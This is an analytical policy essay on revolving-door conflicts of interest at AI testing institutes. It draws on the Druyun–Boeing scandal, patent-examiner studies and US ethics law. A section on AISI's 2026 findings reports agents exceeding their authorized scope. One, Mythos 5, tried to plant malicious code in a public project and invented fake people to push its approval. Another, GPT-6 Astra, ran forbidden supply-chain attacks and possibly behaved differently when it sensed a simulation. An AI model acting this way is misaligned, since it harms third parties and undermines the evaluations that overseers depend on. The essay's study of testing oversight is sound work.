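| 2000 | Settling a dispute over a clause in the contract for the C-17 transport plane | About $412 million, paid to Boeing | Boeing's favors influenced the payment |
| 2001 | Choosing Boeing over four competitors to modernize the electronics of the C-130 transport plane | $4 billion | She felt indebted to Boeing, and a more objective official might have chosen another company |
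| 2002 | Restructuring a NATO program for airborne radar planes (AWACS) | $100 million, paid to Boeing | Her relatives' jobs at Boeing influenced the payment |
| 2002 | Negotiating a lease of 100 KC-767A tanker planes | About $20 billion | She agreed to a higher price than she thought the planes were worth |

A former Air Force official called the price of a tanker lease a "parting gift to Boeing", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*. She also gave Boeing another manufacturer's pricing data, which she considered confidential at the time. The government later canceled the lease.

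The favors began two years before anyone discussed a job for Druyun herself. In 2000 she asked Michael Sears, Boeing's chief financial officer, to help find jobs at the company for her daughter's boyfriend and then for her daughter, and Boeing hired both. She admitted favoring the C-17 payment because her future son-in-law was looking for a job at Boeing, according to Government Executive's *Ex-Pentagon procurement executive gets jail time* (2004). When her daughter later feared being fired for poor performance, Druyun asked a senior Boeing official to prevent it. An AI institute that asked testers only about their own job plans would miss family ties like these.

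### Where the controls failed

Federal law barred Druyun from working on matters that affected a company while she was negotiating a job with it. On August 26, 2002, she formally recused herself from everything involving Lockheed Martin, which was also recruiting her, so she knew the procedure. She didn't recuse herself from Boeing matters until November 5. The statement of facts in Sears's criminal case, published by the Department of Justice (2004), describes what happened between those dates.

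At a meeting on August 13, Druyun told Sears that she was thinking of retiring. He said he would like to discuss a job at the appropriate time, and she replied that she first had to finish some work involving Boeing. The rule would have worked if they had waited until she finished that work to discuss the job.

In September, Druyun's daughter began sending Sears encrypted emails. She described the job her mother wanted and what Lockheed was offering, and told him when to call. In one email, she explained that her mother couldn't talk to him yet because of the tanker lease. Druyun could now negotiate with Boeing through her daughter without, in a narrow sense, talking to the company about a job herself.

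Boeing's senior executives discussed hiring her on October 7 and 8. They chose a post in missile defense, outside the Air Force's purchasing, to avoid conflicts of interest after she joined. The precaution was sensible, but she was still handling Boeing's contracts in her current job.

On October 17 Sears and Druyun met alone for about half an hour in a conference room at Orlando's airport. She told him that she had not recused herself from Boeing matters and shouldn't be discussing a job, but they went on to discuss salary, a signing bonus and a start date. They also talked about cost and delivery problems with the F-22 fighter, on which Boeing was a subcontractor. The next day Sears emailed four other top executives about his "non-meeting" and recommended a formal offer of $250,000 a year with a $50,000 bonus. Four days later, Druyun took part in a Pentagon meeting about a fair price for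 the tankers.

The Air Force relied on Druyun to report her own conflicts of interest, and she reported only the one with Lockheed. Boeing could have stopped its talks with her, but the executive who knew most about them was recruiting her. In 2005 GAO found that neither of the agencies overseeing defense contractors had assessed the contractors' practices for hiring government employees. An independent review of one of the largest contractors had found that the company relied too heavily on employees to monitor themselves.

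Supervision had failed too. Marvin Sambur, Druyun's last boss, told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that she had become unusually powerful by taking advantage of a flawed bureaucracy, though he had an obvious interest in blaming her rather than the Air Force. A stricter review of her contracts might have caught some of the problems even if no one knew about her family or job plans. The Los Angeles Times also reported that in April 2004, months before she admitted any favoritism, the inspector general concluded that she had not followed proper contracting procedures on the AWACS deal.

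Outsiders eventually exposed the job talks. In the summer of 2003, journalists and members of Congress questioned the tanker lease and Boeing's hiring of Druyun, who had negotiated it. Boeing hired outside lawyers to investigate. Before they interviewed Druyun, she emailed Sears a version of events that left out the Orlando meeting and dated their first job discussion to November 5, the day she recused herself. Boeing fired them both in November 2003.

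### The punishments and the unknown cost

Druyun pleaded guilty in April 2004 to conspiring to break the conflict-of-interest law but maintained that the job talks had not affected her decisions. She admitted their influence only after failing a lie detector test in July, according to Government Executive's *Air Force acquisition chief won support of ex-colleagues before sentencing* (2004). On October 1 a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison, seven months of community confinement and a $5,000 fine (Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, *Former US Air Force Official Sentenced After Pleading Guilty*, 2004). Boeing (2004) said her admissions "came as a total surprise". Sears pleaded guilty that November and received four months in prison.

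In June 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $615 million, made up of a $565 million civil settlement and a $50 million penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006). The agreement required an ethics program with particular attention to hiring former officials. Boeing's top lawyer also had to certify twice a year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying, according to the Department of Justice's text of the agreement.

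The $615 million covered both the Druyun case and a separate one in which the government alleged that Boeing had used documents from Lockheed to compete for rocket launches, so it doesn't measure what Druyun's favors cost. Deputy Attorney General Paul McNulty told the Senate that the two sides in such a settlement may agree on a total without agreeing on the value of each part. He also said that Druyun's admissions were "insufficient to establish any direct or specific loss" (McNulty, in *Statement of Deputy Attorney General Paul J. McNulty*).

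To calculate a loss, prosecutors would have needed to know what an unbiased official would have paid. She agreed to a C-17 settlement of $412 million. Her bias cost the public $32 million if an unbiased official would have paid $380 million, but nothing if that official would also have paid $412 million.

The case is therefore strong evidence of Druyun's motives, but not of how much damage her favors did. She may have told prosecutors what they wanted to hear because she was awaiting sentencing, but the emails and the AWACS finding support parts of her account. The case can't show how common such favors are, since it came to light partly because the tanker lease was already controversial. The damage would be even harder to calculate in AI testing, where a favor might be one sentence left out of a report.

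### What investors expect from the revolving door

In *The Value of the Revolving Door*, Luechinger and Moser (2012) collected career data on 383 people whom presidents from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama chose for Pentagon posts that need Senate approval. They measured how companies' share prices reacted to 85 announcements that someone with ties to the company would join the Pentagon, and to 85 announcements that the company had hired a former appointee.

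A share price may rise on the day of an announcement just because the whole market rose. To remove this effect, the researchers calculated an abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

They used earlier trading to estimate *α*, the share's usual drift, and *β*, its sensitivity to the market. If *α* is zero, *β* is 1.2 and the market rises by 1%, the share should rise by 1.2%. If it rises by 2% instead, the abnormal return is 0.8%.

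When someone connected to a company was appointed to a Pentagon post, the company's shares had an average abnormal return of 0.82% that day, or $164 million for a company worth $20 billion. The average was 1.20% for less expected appointments. Shares gained 0.79% when a company hired a former appointee, but this result is less reliable because it depends partly on a few extreme cases. The published version, *The value of the revolving door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014), also found gains for political appointments. The same researchers later found similar reactions in the European Union, which were stronger when a former commissioner moved directly to a company.

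The researchers tested several other explanations for the gains. They found no effect when they moved the appointment dates 30 to 150 trading days earlier. The gains remained after they adjusted for the company's industry, so investors weren't just expecting a friendlier Pentagon for all defense companies. Share prices also rose by a similar amount in 19 cases where the person had already left the company, so investors weren't simply glad to see an executive go. In 13 cases where a nominee withdrew or an appointee died, prices fell by an average of 0.52%, but that is too few cases to rule out chance.

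Luechinger and Moser acknowledge that the gains reflect investors' expectations and don't prove wrongdoing by any official, but they find it hard to think of a reason for the gains other than conflicts of interest. Investors could have had at least two others. A president who picks an executive from a missile company may be planning to buy more missiles, which would help that company more than a shipbuilder in the same industry. The new official may also help the Pentagon understand a good product it had overlooked. And investors may overestimate what a connection is worth.

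Other evidence on investors' reactions is mixed. A study cited by Luechinger and Moser found that investors in companies connected to Vice President Dick Cheney did not react significantly to important news about him and his health. *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door* (Koch, Luechinger and Moser, 2024) studied executives and directors who joined Trump's first-term cabinet or Biden's. Share prices rose strongly for nominees' companies and fell modestly for those of the runners-up.

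Koch and colleagues also used betting odds to adjust for how likely investors already thought each appointment was. For example, if a nominee's chances rise from 60% to nearly 100% and the company's shares rise by 1%, that gain reflects only the last 40 percentage points, so the whole connection would be worth about 2.5% of the company's share price.

Contracts reflect officials' decisions more directly than investors' expectations do. Luechinger and Moser cite research by Goldman, Rocholl and So, who found that companies with former politicians on their boards saw their government contracts grow faster after a change in the political landscape. This suggests that connections affect the contracts themselves. But a connected company can win more work by learning what an agency wants and offering it at a fair price, so a larger total doesn't prove that the government overpaid. Better evidence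 would compare prices for similar goods, or the number of competing bids, before and after an official moved.

### The case for letting officials move

Both the Pentagon and its contractors benefit from this movement. GAO reports that contractors gain the knowledge and skills former officials developed in government, while the Pentagon communicates more easily with contractors whose staff know how it works. Officials from industry also bring knowledge that career staff may lack. In the 2012 study, nearly 21% of the appointees came from the private sector, including law and consulting firms, and about 28% went there afterwards.

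Another argument for allowing movement is that the prospect of a better-paid job later may attract people to government work, as at AISI, though it can also make them leave sooner. Few of the officials who left government appear in GAO's count for the 14 contractors, so banning those jobs might affect overall staffing only slightly. A ban could still matter a lot in a specialty where a few companies employ nearly all the experts, as in frontier AI.

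Officials with the relevant expertise often have a conflict of interest too. Luechinger and Moser describe Gerald Cann, who led undersea warfare work at the contractor General Dynamics before he took charge of the Navy's research and purchasing. He then had to choose among three anti-submarine weapons, one of which he had developed at the company. His experience qualified him to compare them but made it harder for him to be neutral. A former lab engineer at AISI would face the same problem if she had to test a safeguard she had helped build.

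### Buying weapons and testing models

A corrupt bargain should be less tempting in AI testing than in defense procurement. A company can easily see a procurement official's favor because it receives the contract or the money, but a lab may never notice a tester's leniency. Boeing also stood to gain billions of dollars from Druyun's decisions, while most of an AI tester's findings are worth far less to a lab.

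A softened test report would be harder to detect than a corrupt contract award. A losing bidder has a reason to complain about a suspicious contract, and several of Boeing's competitors filed protests with GAO after Druyun admitted favoring the company. When a tester softens a report, no competitor loses a contract, and the people at risk from the model don't know that anything is missing. Auditors can also question the price of a weapons contract later, and the armed forces may notice if a weapon doesn't work because they have to use it.

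Governments are also customers of the AI companies whose models they test. The National Security Agency, for example, has reportedly used an Anthropic model. This double role could make testing stricter. An agency that plans to give a model access to secret files has good reason to want the model's flaws found first. It can also refuse to buy the model until the company fixes them, which gives the testers' findings leverage that voluntary testing lacks.

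An agency that already depends on a model may prefer not to hear about the model's flaws. An earlier episode in Druyun's career suggests how this can happen. In 1993 the Pentagon's inspector general reportedly accused her and four other Air Force officials of secretly speeding up about $349 million in payments to McDonnell Douglas, the financially troubled company building the C-17. The inspector general found no crime, and critics said the report was poor and applied the wrong rules. But if the accusation was right, the officials helped the company because the Air Force needed its plane, and they did not need a job offer to do so.

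Government purchases could also make a tester's favor more valuable to a lab. If a mild report from CAISI helped a lab win a $200 million contract, the lab would have far more reason to reward the tester who wrote it than it does when the report leads only to a private conversation about fixes.

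## What the institutes' own conduct shows about their stringency

Druyun's emails and court papers let outsiders reconstruct how she had favored Boeing. No comparable papers exist for AISI or CAISI, so outsiders have to judge the institutes mostly by what they publish. In 2026 AISI published several findings that embarrassed Anthropic and OpenAI, while CAISI almost stopped publishing.

### Adverse findings about Anthropic and OpenAI

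On August 4, 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents it was testing in late July had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that its staff ran 122 times with seven models. AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

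On September 28 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked software outside the permitted scope of a simulated test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried such an attack through in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block this behavior, and warned that Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

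This result seemed to conflict with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on September 3, which describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. The two findings could both be true, because OpenAI relied partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, while AISI drew on earlier incidents to look for a particular kind of failure. But a tester who wanted to please OpenAI could have used that difference in method as an excuse to leave the result out.

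Jade Leung, who used to work at OpenAI, was AISI's chief technology officer until the end of September. AISI published both findings while she held that position. This is evidence against the crudest fear about hiring from labs, that an institute with lab alumni at the top will protect their old employers.

AISI's disclosure of the July incident is weaker evidence that it is strict. The incident would have been hard to hide, because the malicious code was on a public website and AISI had to warn the people affected. Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents of their own in July. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a second tester disclosed more cases on the same day as AISI.

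A report that a model is dangerously capable may not hurt the company, since customers also learn from it that the model is powerful. OpenAI itself announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. Findings that a model ignores its limits, or that its safeguards fail, are more embarrassing for the company and therefore better evidence that an institute is strict.

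The titles and summaries in the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) list of blog posts up to October 26, 2026 mention several Anthropic and OpenAI models but no Google model, although AISI has hired senior people from Google DeepMind and has a research partnership with it. The omission may be innocent, since Google might publish AISI's results in its own documents, or AISI might include Google's models in posts that cover several models without naming them. The list alone can't show whether AISI has been gentler with Google.

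### Who controls what the public sees

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to have published rules on how long a developer may delay a report, whether the developer may ask for changes, or who decides when the two disagree. When AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, it referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for the lessons.

Companies also publish some of AISI's findings. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. The Astra finding seems to have come out the same way, since Forkast mentioned it in early September, about three weeks before AISI's own post. This gets a finding out near the launch, when it matters most, but the company decides how prominent to make it. OpenAI's seven-point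 overview of Astra's safety doesn't mention AISI's result.

Ministers can see findings before the public does. On December 1, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated network. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the prime minister had the results before he spoke about control of AI on November 30, and OpenAI had released the newer model two weeks earlier. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

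When AISI and a company disagree in public, no third party decides who is right. After AISI disclosed the July incident, OpenAI stressed that AISI hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. AISI had already listed this as a possible cause, so the two accounts differed mainly in emphasis.

Disagreements settled before publication are more worrying because they leave no public trace. Suppose an institute writes in a draft that a safeguard "fails easily", the developer objects, and the institute changes the wording to "can fail under sustained attack" in the final report. Readers see only the final wording, so they can't tell whether the change corrected an exaggeration or favored the company.

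Some secrecy is sensible, because criminals can learn the attack from a detailed report and the developer needs time to fix the flaw. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent evaluation and "tiered disclosure", which would give different audiences different amounts of detail. AISI could, for example, publish how serious a flaw was while showing the method only to vetted experts. It could also publish the date when it first told the developer, which would reveal long delays without helping an attacker.

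### CAISI stops publishing

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told three agencies other than CAISI to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) says the order let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Later that month, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to unnamed sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (cited in Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

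Two people told Transformer that the testing itself continued. The Commerce Department had also removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Members of both parties objected. Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on June 30 to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that its reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones. On August 13 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports, removing the documents about the agreements and replacing CAISI's directors. In his letter, which Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published, he also asked whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda. The department does not appear to have answered publicly.

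CAISI did publish one assessment after the halt, a joint report with AISI in July on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The institutes found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks and that it trailed the leading American models in cyber ability. An administration that wanted to protect American companies would be happy to publish this, but one report is too little to show a pattern. CAISI might also have found it hard to hold back work it had done with AISI.

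Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August the White House reviewed a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but wouldn't release it. The companies therefore know more than the public about how the government will judge their models. Semafor reports that the government was asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor's columnist thought the government had little to hide because its methods were still at such an early stage.

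In November, two anonymous former officials said the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, according to ABC News. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. The article gives no example of anyone changing a finding, but an informal arrangement would make such a change harder to trace because there may be no written record of who asked for it.

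### Political direction and the revolving door

Political direction and the revolving door threaten an institute's independence in different ways. A tester who owns shares in Anthropic or hopes to work there has a personal reason to favor the company, which her colleagues may not have. A White House order applies to all of them, and it can favor or punish a company for reasons unrelated to anyone's job, such as the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

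The remedies differ too. Requiring every tester at CAISI to sell her shares would not stop officials from blocking a report. Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's role into law and so make the center harder for a hostile administration to sideline, but the bill would not stop a tester from softening her own draft.

If CAISI found a serious flaw in an OpenAI model and published nothing, a tester might have played it down, or the White House might have stopped the report. The reported order applied to CAISI's model reports in general, and it came from above Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI and was CAISI's head of AI safety when the halt began. Someone who knew about his career but not the order might blame him for the lack of public criticism of OpenAI.

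The two threats can also combine. A company that fails to win over the testers can lobby their political bosses, and testers who are tired of political interference may leave for a lab.

AISI's strict-looking reports are no easier to interpret. Teams produce them, so readers can't tell who chose to stop a test or change a sentence. AISI's testers might have reported the Astra result because they were impartial or because a dramatic finding would impress employers. Testers without lab ties might have found the same problem, or more problems. Only a comparison of testers with and without ties to the same company could show whether those ties affect how strict testers are.

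### A template from the patent office

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) makes this kind of comparison at the US patent office. Its examiners are technical specialists who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Law firms file most applications for inventors, and some examiners later join those firms for higher pay. The study covers about a million applications, 7% of which went to examiners who later made this move.

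Two features make the setting unusually good for research. The office assigns applications almost at random within each technical specialty, so examiners can't easily pick the strong ones from a favorite firm. The decision's cover sheet also includes the examiner's name, so the law firm knows who made it.

In simplified form, the researchers estimated this equation:

chance of a patent = *examiner* + *firm* + *year* + *β* × *hire*

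The first three terms control for examiners who are generous to everyone, firms that file better applications, and changes over time. *Hire* is 1 if the firm later hired that examiner and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the extra generosity toward a future employer. Suppose an examiner's usual record and a firm's usual quality together predict that she will approve 65% of its applications. If she approves 74% and the firm later hires her, the unexplained nine percentage points are evidence of favoritism.

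Patent examiners' approval rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points (12.6% to 17.6%) higher for applications from firms that later hired them. The resulting patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

An examiner could have approved a firm's patents and later joined it because she admired its work, even if she wasn't thinking about a job when she approved them. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore ran further checks.

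- They looked at other firms that the examiner might have joined. Examiners approved about five points more applications from firms in the same postal area as their future employer.
- They compared good and bad job markets. The extra generosity averaged 16 points in years of strong private hiring but 7.4 points in weak years.
- They looked at where examiners had gone to college, because people often take jobs near their old college. Examiners who later left were more generous to firms close to theirs, while those who stayed at the office were not.

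Admiration for one firm can't easily explain all of this. The researchers don't claim that anyone struck a deal, since an examiner may just avoid annoying people she will soon ask for a job. They also warn against rushing to ban such moves. Examiners who left seem to have made slightly better decisions than their colleagues, apart from the patents they granted to future employers, and a ban might keep talented people away.

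### The same test for AI testers

A similar study of AI testers would ask whether they were easier on models from developers that later hired them. An institute would need to keep these records:

- who worked on each evaluation, and how the institute assigned them
- how long they tested, and what they found
- every draft of the report, so that outsiders who don't know the tester or company could score how severe the wording was
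- where testers worked before, and for several years after they left
- flaws that other people later found in the same models, which would play the role of the patent citations.

The check on job markets would work well for AI testing institutes, because labs hire more in some years than others. The college check would be harder to copy. Having an old mentor at a lab might predict where a tester goes next, but the friendship could also make her trust the lab's models more, even if she never wanted to work there.

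The biggest problem is the small number of testers. Imagine that 12 testers leave for labs, each after five evaluations of their future employer's models. That gives 60 evaluations to compare with 60 by colleagues who stayed. Suppose that half of all evaluations normally report a serious flaw. A standard rule of thumb gives the smallest difference that such a study would probably detect:

smallest gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

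Here *p* is the usual share of evaluations that report a serious flaw, 0.5, and *n* is the number of evaluations in each group, 60. The smallest gap researchers could expect to detect is about 26 percentage points. But five evaluations by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the 60 might provide only as much information as 33 independent ones, which would raise the gap to 34 points. The leavers would then have to report serious flaws in only 16% of their evaluations, instead of 50%, for researchers to expect to notice.

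An effect as large as the one at the patent office, roughly 10 points, would probably go undetected. Detecting it reliably would require about 140 leavers, more than AISI's entire technical staff, with five evaluations each. A small study could also exaggerate the effect. At this sample size, only a gap of at least 24 points would be statistically significant, so a true effect of 10 points would appear more than twice as large if the result reached significance.

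Institutes could improve the odds by pooling their records and measuring hours of testing, which gives more information than a yes or no. Having a second tester examine the same model without seeing the first one's results would help even more, because the model's actual danger would be the same for both. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends a test when its estimate is precise or stable enough. If testers had to follow a stopping rule like this, an unexplained early stop would stand out.

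### Testers compared with other officials

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that whether the revolving door is good or bad depends on the agency. AI testers differ from bank examiners and procurement officials in ways that could make favoritism more or less likely.

| | AI testers at AISI and CAISI | Bank examiners | Procurement officials |
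|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Very wide, from what to test to how to word the result | Wide on some questions, but within a fixed scale of grades | Wide, but within purchasing rules |
| Power over the company | None to punish it or block a release | Agency can order changes or remove deposit insurance | Can pay less or choose a competitor |
| Possible industry employers | A handful of frontier developers, plus testing firms | A large number of banks and their advisers | A few big contractors in many specialties |
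| Visibility of errors | Low, unless someone else finds the flaw | Moderate, because another examiner may regrade the bank and banks can fail | Moderate, because losing bidders complain and auditors check prices |

Testers risk more by annoying a possible employer because they have so few. A tester who angers one of five labs may have lost a fifth of her best-paid options, whereas a bank examiner who angers one bank can apply to hundreds of others. The lab's competitors might be glad to hire the tester, though.

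Testers compare worst on visibility, even though AISI has been open about some of its mistakes. In August it admitted that faulty instructions had misled some agents into believing they couldn't complete the task without going beyond its scope. It also planned an outside review by METR. In December it disclosed that a network error had given the models an easier starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

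Neither mistake made a developer's model look safer than it was, which is what a tester's leniency would do. Such leniency could stay hidden until someone else found the flaw. When AISI disclosed the July incident, it said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behavior its staff might have missed. If it published how many cases it found, and in which companies' models, outsiders would have a first measure of how often its testers overlook something serious.

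## Rules on recusal, divestment and waiting periods

American ethics law allows a frontier lab's employee to join CAISI and rarely stops a CAISI tester from joining a lab, but it limits what CAISI staff can work on while they have ties to a company and what they can ask of the government after they leave. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, a chapter of an online textbook on government ethics, describes the law as aiming to "regulate what it cannot prohibit".

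### Standing aside from a former employer's matters

If a researcher resigns from Anthropic and starts at CAISI the following week, a federal regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, applies to her. She should stay out of any matter in which Anthropic is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. The restriction lasts for one year from her resignation. *Personal and business relationships* (Office of Government Ethics, 2025) states that her reputation for honesty is irrelevant, so her new boss can't clear her just because everyone trusts her. The period is two years if Anthropic gave her a special payment when she left, beyond its normal pay scheme.

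An agency can waive the one-year rule if the government's need for the employee outweighs the doubts about her impartiality. The factors it can consider include how much discretion the work involves and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. At CAISI these two factors would often conflict, because testers have a lot of discretion but are hard to replace. The regulation gives the example of a recruit to the SEC whose old brokerage is under investigation for insider trading. The SEC might have to keep her off the investigation but could let her review one of the brokerage's routine filings. An agency doesn't have to record a waiver in writing unless the employee asks, so outsiders may never learn of it.

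Two of the regulation's other examples involve product testing. In one, a Defense Department employee leads the testing of a jet engine, and their lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. The employee has good reason to think people would question the arrangement. In the other, an employee who tests a contractor's avionics can keep doing so after their child takes a job in the contractor's human resources department. The rule can therefore cover a close friendship between a tester and a lab's engineer, but the tester will usually have to raise it herself.

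The one-year rule has two gaps. It applies only when the former employer is a party to the matter or represents one, so the Anthropic researcher could test an OpenAI model in her first week, even if she wants Anthropic to win. Paul Christiano went further than the rule requires by promising to stay out of all model evaluations, not just OpenAI's. The rule also expires after 12 months, when she could test Anthropic's models however long she had worked there. Even after the first year, the Department of Justice considers how it would look for its senior officials to work on a former employer's matters.

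The institute also loses the most from a recusal at the start, when the recruit's knowledge of her old lab is most current. By the time she is allowed to test the lab's models, it may have replaced the systems she knew.

### Selling shares

A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. Unlike the one-year rule, it applies to a tester for as long as she owns shares in an AI company. She can either sell the shares or stay out of matters that affect the company for her whole time at CAISI.

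If ethics rules require an official to sell her shares, the Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture, which lets her postpone capital gains tax. She must get the certificate before she sells and put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. If she sells $2 million in shares that cost her almost nothing, a 20% tax would be about $400,000, which the certificate lets her keep invested. It doesn't compensate her for the gains she would miss if the lab doubled in value.

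*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, points out that former employees may struggle to sell their equity quickly while a lab is still private. CAISI would then have to keep a recruit in that position away from her old employer's models until she found a buyer.

### Looking for the next job

The same statute applies when an official negotiates for a job. CustomsMobile's *Overview*, a copy of the federal regulation, explains that she can't work personally and substantially on a matter that she knows will affect the prospective employer's finances. Another part of the regulation, CustomsMobile's *Recusal while seeking employment*, extends this to officials who are seeking a job but haven't started negotiating. An official who has only sent an unsolicited résumé and received no expression of interest is exempt, unless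 the matter involves specific parties, such as a test of one company's model. A tester who emails her résumé to OpenAI therefore has to stop testing its model immediately, though she could keep working on a test method for the whole industry until OpenAI shows interest.

Recusal can be very informal. Under the Department of Commerce's *2020 Summary of Ethics Rules on Post-Employment Activities*, telling the person who assigned the work could be enough. The system relies on employees to report themselves, and this failed in the case of Darleen Druyun.

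The law can't do much about a tester who hopes for a job at a lab but hasn't applied for one. Under the quid pro quo hypothesis, she might be lenient toward the lab for a year and apply only after her last report on it. An institute could hardly make testers recuse themselves from every lab they might like to work for, because some would have to recuse themselves from all of them.

### Does an evaluation count as a "particular matter"?

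Most of these rules apply to a "particular matter", and several apply only if it involves "specific parties". The Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) defines a particular matter as deliberation, decision or action focused on the interests of specific people or an identifiable class of them. Contracts, applications and investigations qualify. A matter involves "specific parties" if someone could name them.

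A test of one company's named model, under an agreement with that company, almost certainly meets both conditions. The test doesn't have to end in a legal decision, since "action" is enough, and the jet engine example treats a product test the same way. But the Commerce Department doesn't appear to have published guidance on how the definition applies to CAISI.

It is less clear what counts as a single matter. If each model is a separate matter, a ban that covers GPT-6 Astra may not cover its successor, and labs replace their models within months. The testing agreement between CAISI and OpenAI could also be a matter, and it might last for years. But a ban based on the agreement would mainly restrict the officials who negotiated it, not a tester who had no part in its terms.

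Some of these rules don't apply to work that covers the whole industry. For example, if CAISI writes a standard method for testing every frontier developer's cyber safeguards, this may be a particular matter, because it affects a small, identifiable class of companies, but it doesn't involve specific parties. A tester who owns Anthropic shares might therefore have to stay out of it under the financial-interest statute. But the one-year rule on former employers wouldn't apply, and neither would the main restriction on what testers can do after they leave. A junior tester who wrote the method could therefore join OpenAI and, the next day, lobby CAISI to weaken it.

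### After leaving CAISI

Restrictions on former officials come mainly from 18 U.S.C. 207. Its seven restrictions bar them from certain activities on an employer's behalf, but none bars anyone from taking a job with any employer, according to *18 U.S.C. § 207*, an archived federal ethics guide. Violations carry up to five years in prison.

The broadest post-employment ban lasts as long as the matter does. It bars former officials who worked personally and substantially on a matter with specific parties from contacting the government on another's behalf to influence that matter. A second ban lasts two years after leaving and covers matters that were under the person's official responsibility in their last year in government, even if they didn't work on them. Recusal doesn't lift this ban, so a CAISI team leader who stayed out of Anthropic's tests because she owned shares in the company, while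 her subordinates ran them, still couldn't represent Anthropic to the government on those tests for two years.

Senior employees also have a one-year cooling-off period, during which they can't try to influence their former agency on any matter. In 2026 this applies to civilian staff with base pay of at least $197,220. The Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) treats NIST as a separate agency for this purpose. A senior CAISI employee not confirmed by the Senate would therefore have to wait a year before lobbying NIST, but could immediately lobby the rest of the Commerce Department or the White House on matters she hadn't handled or supervised.

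Even sitting silently in a meeting can count as prohibited contact if the former employee's presence is meant to sway the officials there. The department also gives the example of a former employee who calls to complain about an agency's method of auditing a client, which is very close to what a lab might want a former tester to do.

Consider a junior tester who evaluated one lab's model and then left. Her position would be roughly as follows.

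| What she does in her new job | If she joined the lab whose model she tested | If she joined a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Asks CAISI to change its finding on that model | Illegal | Illegal, even if the competitor wants a harsher finding |
| Contacts CAISI about a model she never worked on or supervised | Legal | Legal |
| Helps colleagues draft a reply to CAISI | Legal, without non-public information | Legal, without non-public information |
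| Shares the tested lab's confidential results | The lab may already have them | Prohibited |
| Runs safety tests for her new employer | Legal | Legal |

Under one US rule, someone involved in a government purchase worth more than $10 million may be unable to accept any pay from the contractor for a year, which can effectively prevent them from taking a job there. The rule could cover a CAISI employee who helped choose a lab for a large contract, but it wouldn't cover ordinary model testing.

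### Why advice inside the company is usually legal

The former tester can advise her new colleagues because Congress was mainly worried about influence over officials. The Department of Energy (2025) says a critical function of section 207 is to stop former employees from using relationships they formed in government to help others deal with it. The Department of the Interior says the lifetime ban is meant to prevent "switching sides". A former official who never contacts the government does neither directly. A ban on all related advice would also come close to a ban on the job, since employers have little use for an expert who can't discuss her subject.

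This makes sense for lobbyists, who are hired for their contacts, but a lab would hire a former tester more for what she can tell its engineers. The only real limit on that is the rule against using non-public information, which covers trade secrets and companies' proprietary information. She can't, for example, tell OpenAI how Anthropic's filter failed. Unpublished details of CAISI's methods are probably non-public too.

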